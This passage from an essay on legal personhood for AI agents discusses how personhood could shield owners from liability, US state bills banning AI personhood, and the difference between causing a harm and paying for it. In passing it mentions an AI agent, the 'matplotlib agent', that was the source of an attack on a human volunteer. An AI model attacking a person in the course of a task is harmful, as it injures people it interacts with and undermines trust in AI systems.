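The volunteer's operator was hard to find, but personhood for agents could also protect people who are easy to find. That was the main worry of Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in a 2017 paper. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017) explains that they did not think electronic personhood absurd. Legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, so they thought it urgent to ask who would benefit. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), Bryson credits the two lawyers, Diamantis and Grant, with far more influence on the paper than she had.

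Suppose a prosperous transport company sets up the flower agent as a legal person with a deposit of $25,000 and withdraws the agent's profits every month. When the agent causes the $100,000 loss, the growers can sue it but receive only $25,000, and the company keeps the profits it has already withdrawn. The growers are worse off than if the agent had been the company's property, because they could have sued the company.

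A court can sometimes disregard a legal person and hold the people behind it liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared this to lightning because it is rare, severe and unprincipled. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared that courts would be even less able to do it with a new kind of legal person for which they had no precedents. Their example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up as a separate legal person to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and the English courts found no rule that made the member states pay them.

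They saw a separate danger in a machine that really did act for itself. It could run out of money and then have no reason to respect anybody's rights. A human debtor can still apologise, work to repay the money or, in some cases, go to prison. They also asked who would speak for the machine in court, since a company sends a human being to speak for it.

The European resolution shows that the liability shield was a real danger. One of its options would have given limited liability to manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. That may be a fair exchange if the fund is large enough, but whether victims are better or worse off would then depend more on the size of the fund than on the robot's legal status. A rule that an agent's deposit adds to what its owner owes and never replaces it would address much of this worry. Leibo and colleagues, who want personhood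 mainly for agents without an owner, could accept that rule. A company with a known address would then gain no protection from liability by making its agent a person, though it could still register the agent for other reasons.

### States that have ruled it out

American legislatures have mostly moved towards forbidding AI personhood. By June 2026, at least nine states had introduced or passed such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* recounts that the Idaho bill covered AI almost by accident, because it also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment.

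The more recent bills go further. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from personhood and declare them nonsentient. Missouri's *HB 1769* would do the same and also bar them from being anyone's spouse. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. According to BillTrack50, the bill would take effect in November and would not affect companies, cities or other existing legal persons.

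It is less clear whether Tennessee's bill has become law. Both chambers passed it in April, by votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Another page of the wiki lists it as signed by the governor, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June.

Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood change little for now, because AI systems are not legal persons under current American law. AI Frontiers and The Regulatory Review both argue that legislatures are acting too soon. A later legislature can repeal these laws, though rarely quickly, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it says they close the question permanently.

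A better criticism is that some of the bills tie legal personhood to sentience, although the two have little to do with each other. A company is a legal person and is not sentient, so even if AI systems certainly feel nothing, that alone is not a reason to deny them legal personhood. The best reason for the bills is the one Bryson, Diamantis and Grant gave, and it would apply equally to a machine that could feel.

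The bills also seem to leave states able to provide most of what the flower growers need. A state that denies an agent personhood could still require its owner to register it and pay a deposit. It could perhaps even seize an ownerless agent's money in an action against the money itself, much as an admiralty court arrests a ship. The bills would prevent the agent from owning the deposit or being sued in its own name, but that matters less to a grower than whether the deposit exists.

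### The source of the harm and the party that pays

Legal accountability of this kind differs from Floridi and Sanders's source accountability. A legislature or court decides whether the flower agent is liable, so Ohio and Oklahoma could make opposite choices about two identical programs. Whether the agent was the source of the loss depends only on what it did and whether it meets the conditions for being an agent.

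The source of a harm is often not the party liable for it. The matplotlib agent was the source of the attack on the volunteer, but he could not have sued it. Under the new European directive, a product may be the source of the harm while its manufacturer pays. Something can be the source of a harm, or liable for it, without being to blame, which may explain why people confuse the two. But a source has to act, whereas a fund, a ship or an insurance company can pay for harm without having done anything.

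Electronic personhood would make the machine that caused the harm also the party that owes the money. Even so, one machine could be penalised for harm that another caused. Under Leibo and colleagues' relational design, a supervising agent could lose some of its powers because an agent beneath it booked the wrong lorries.
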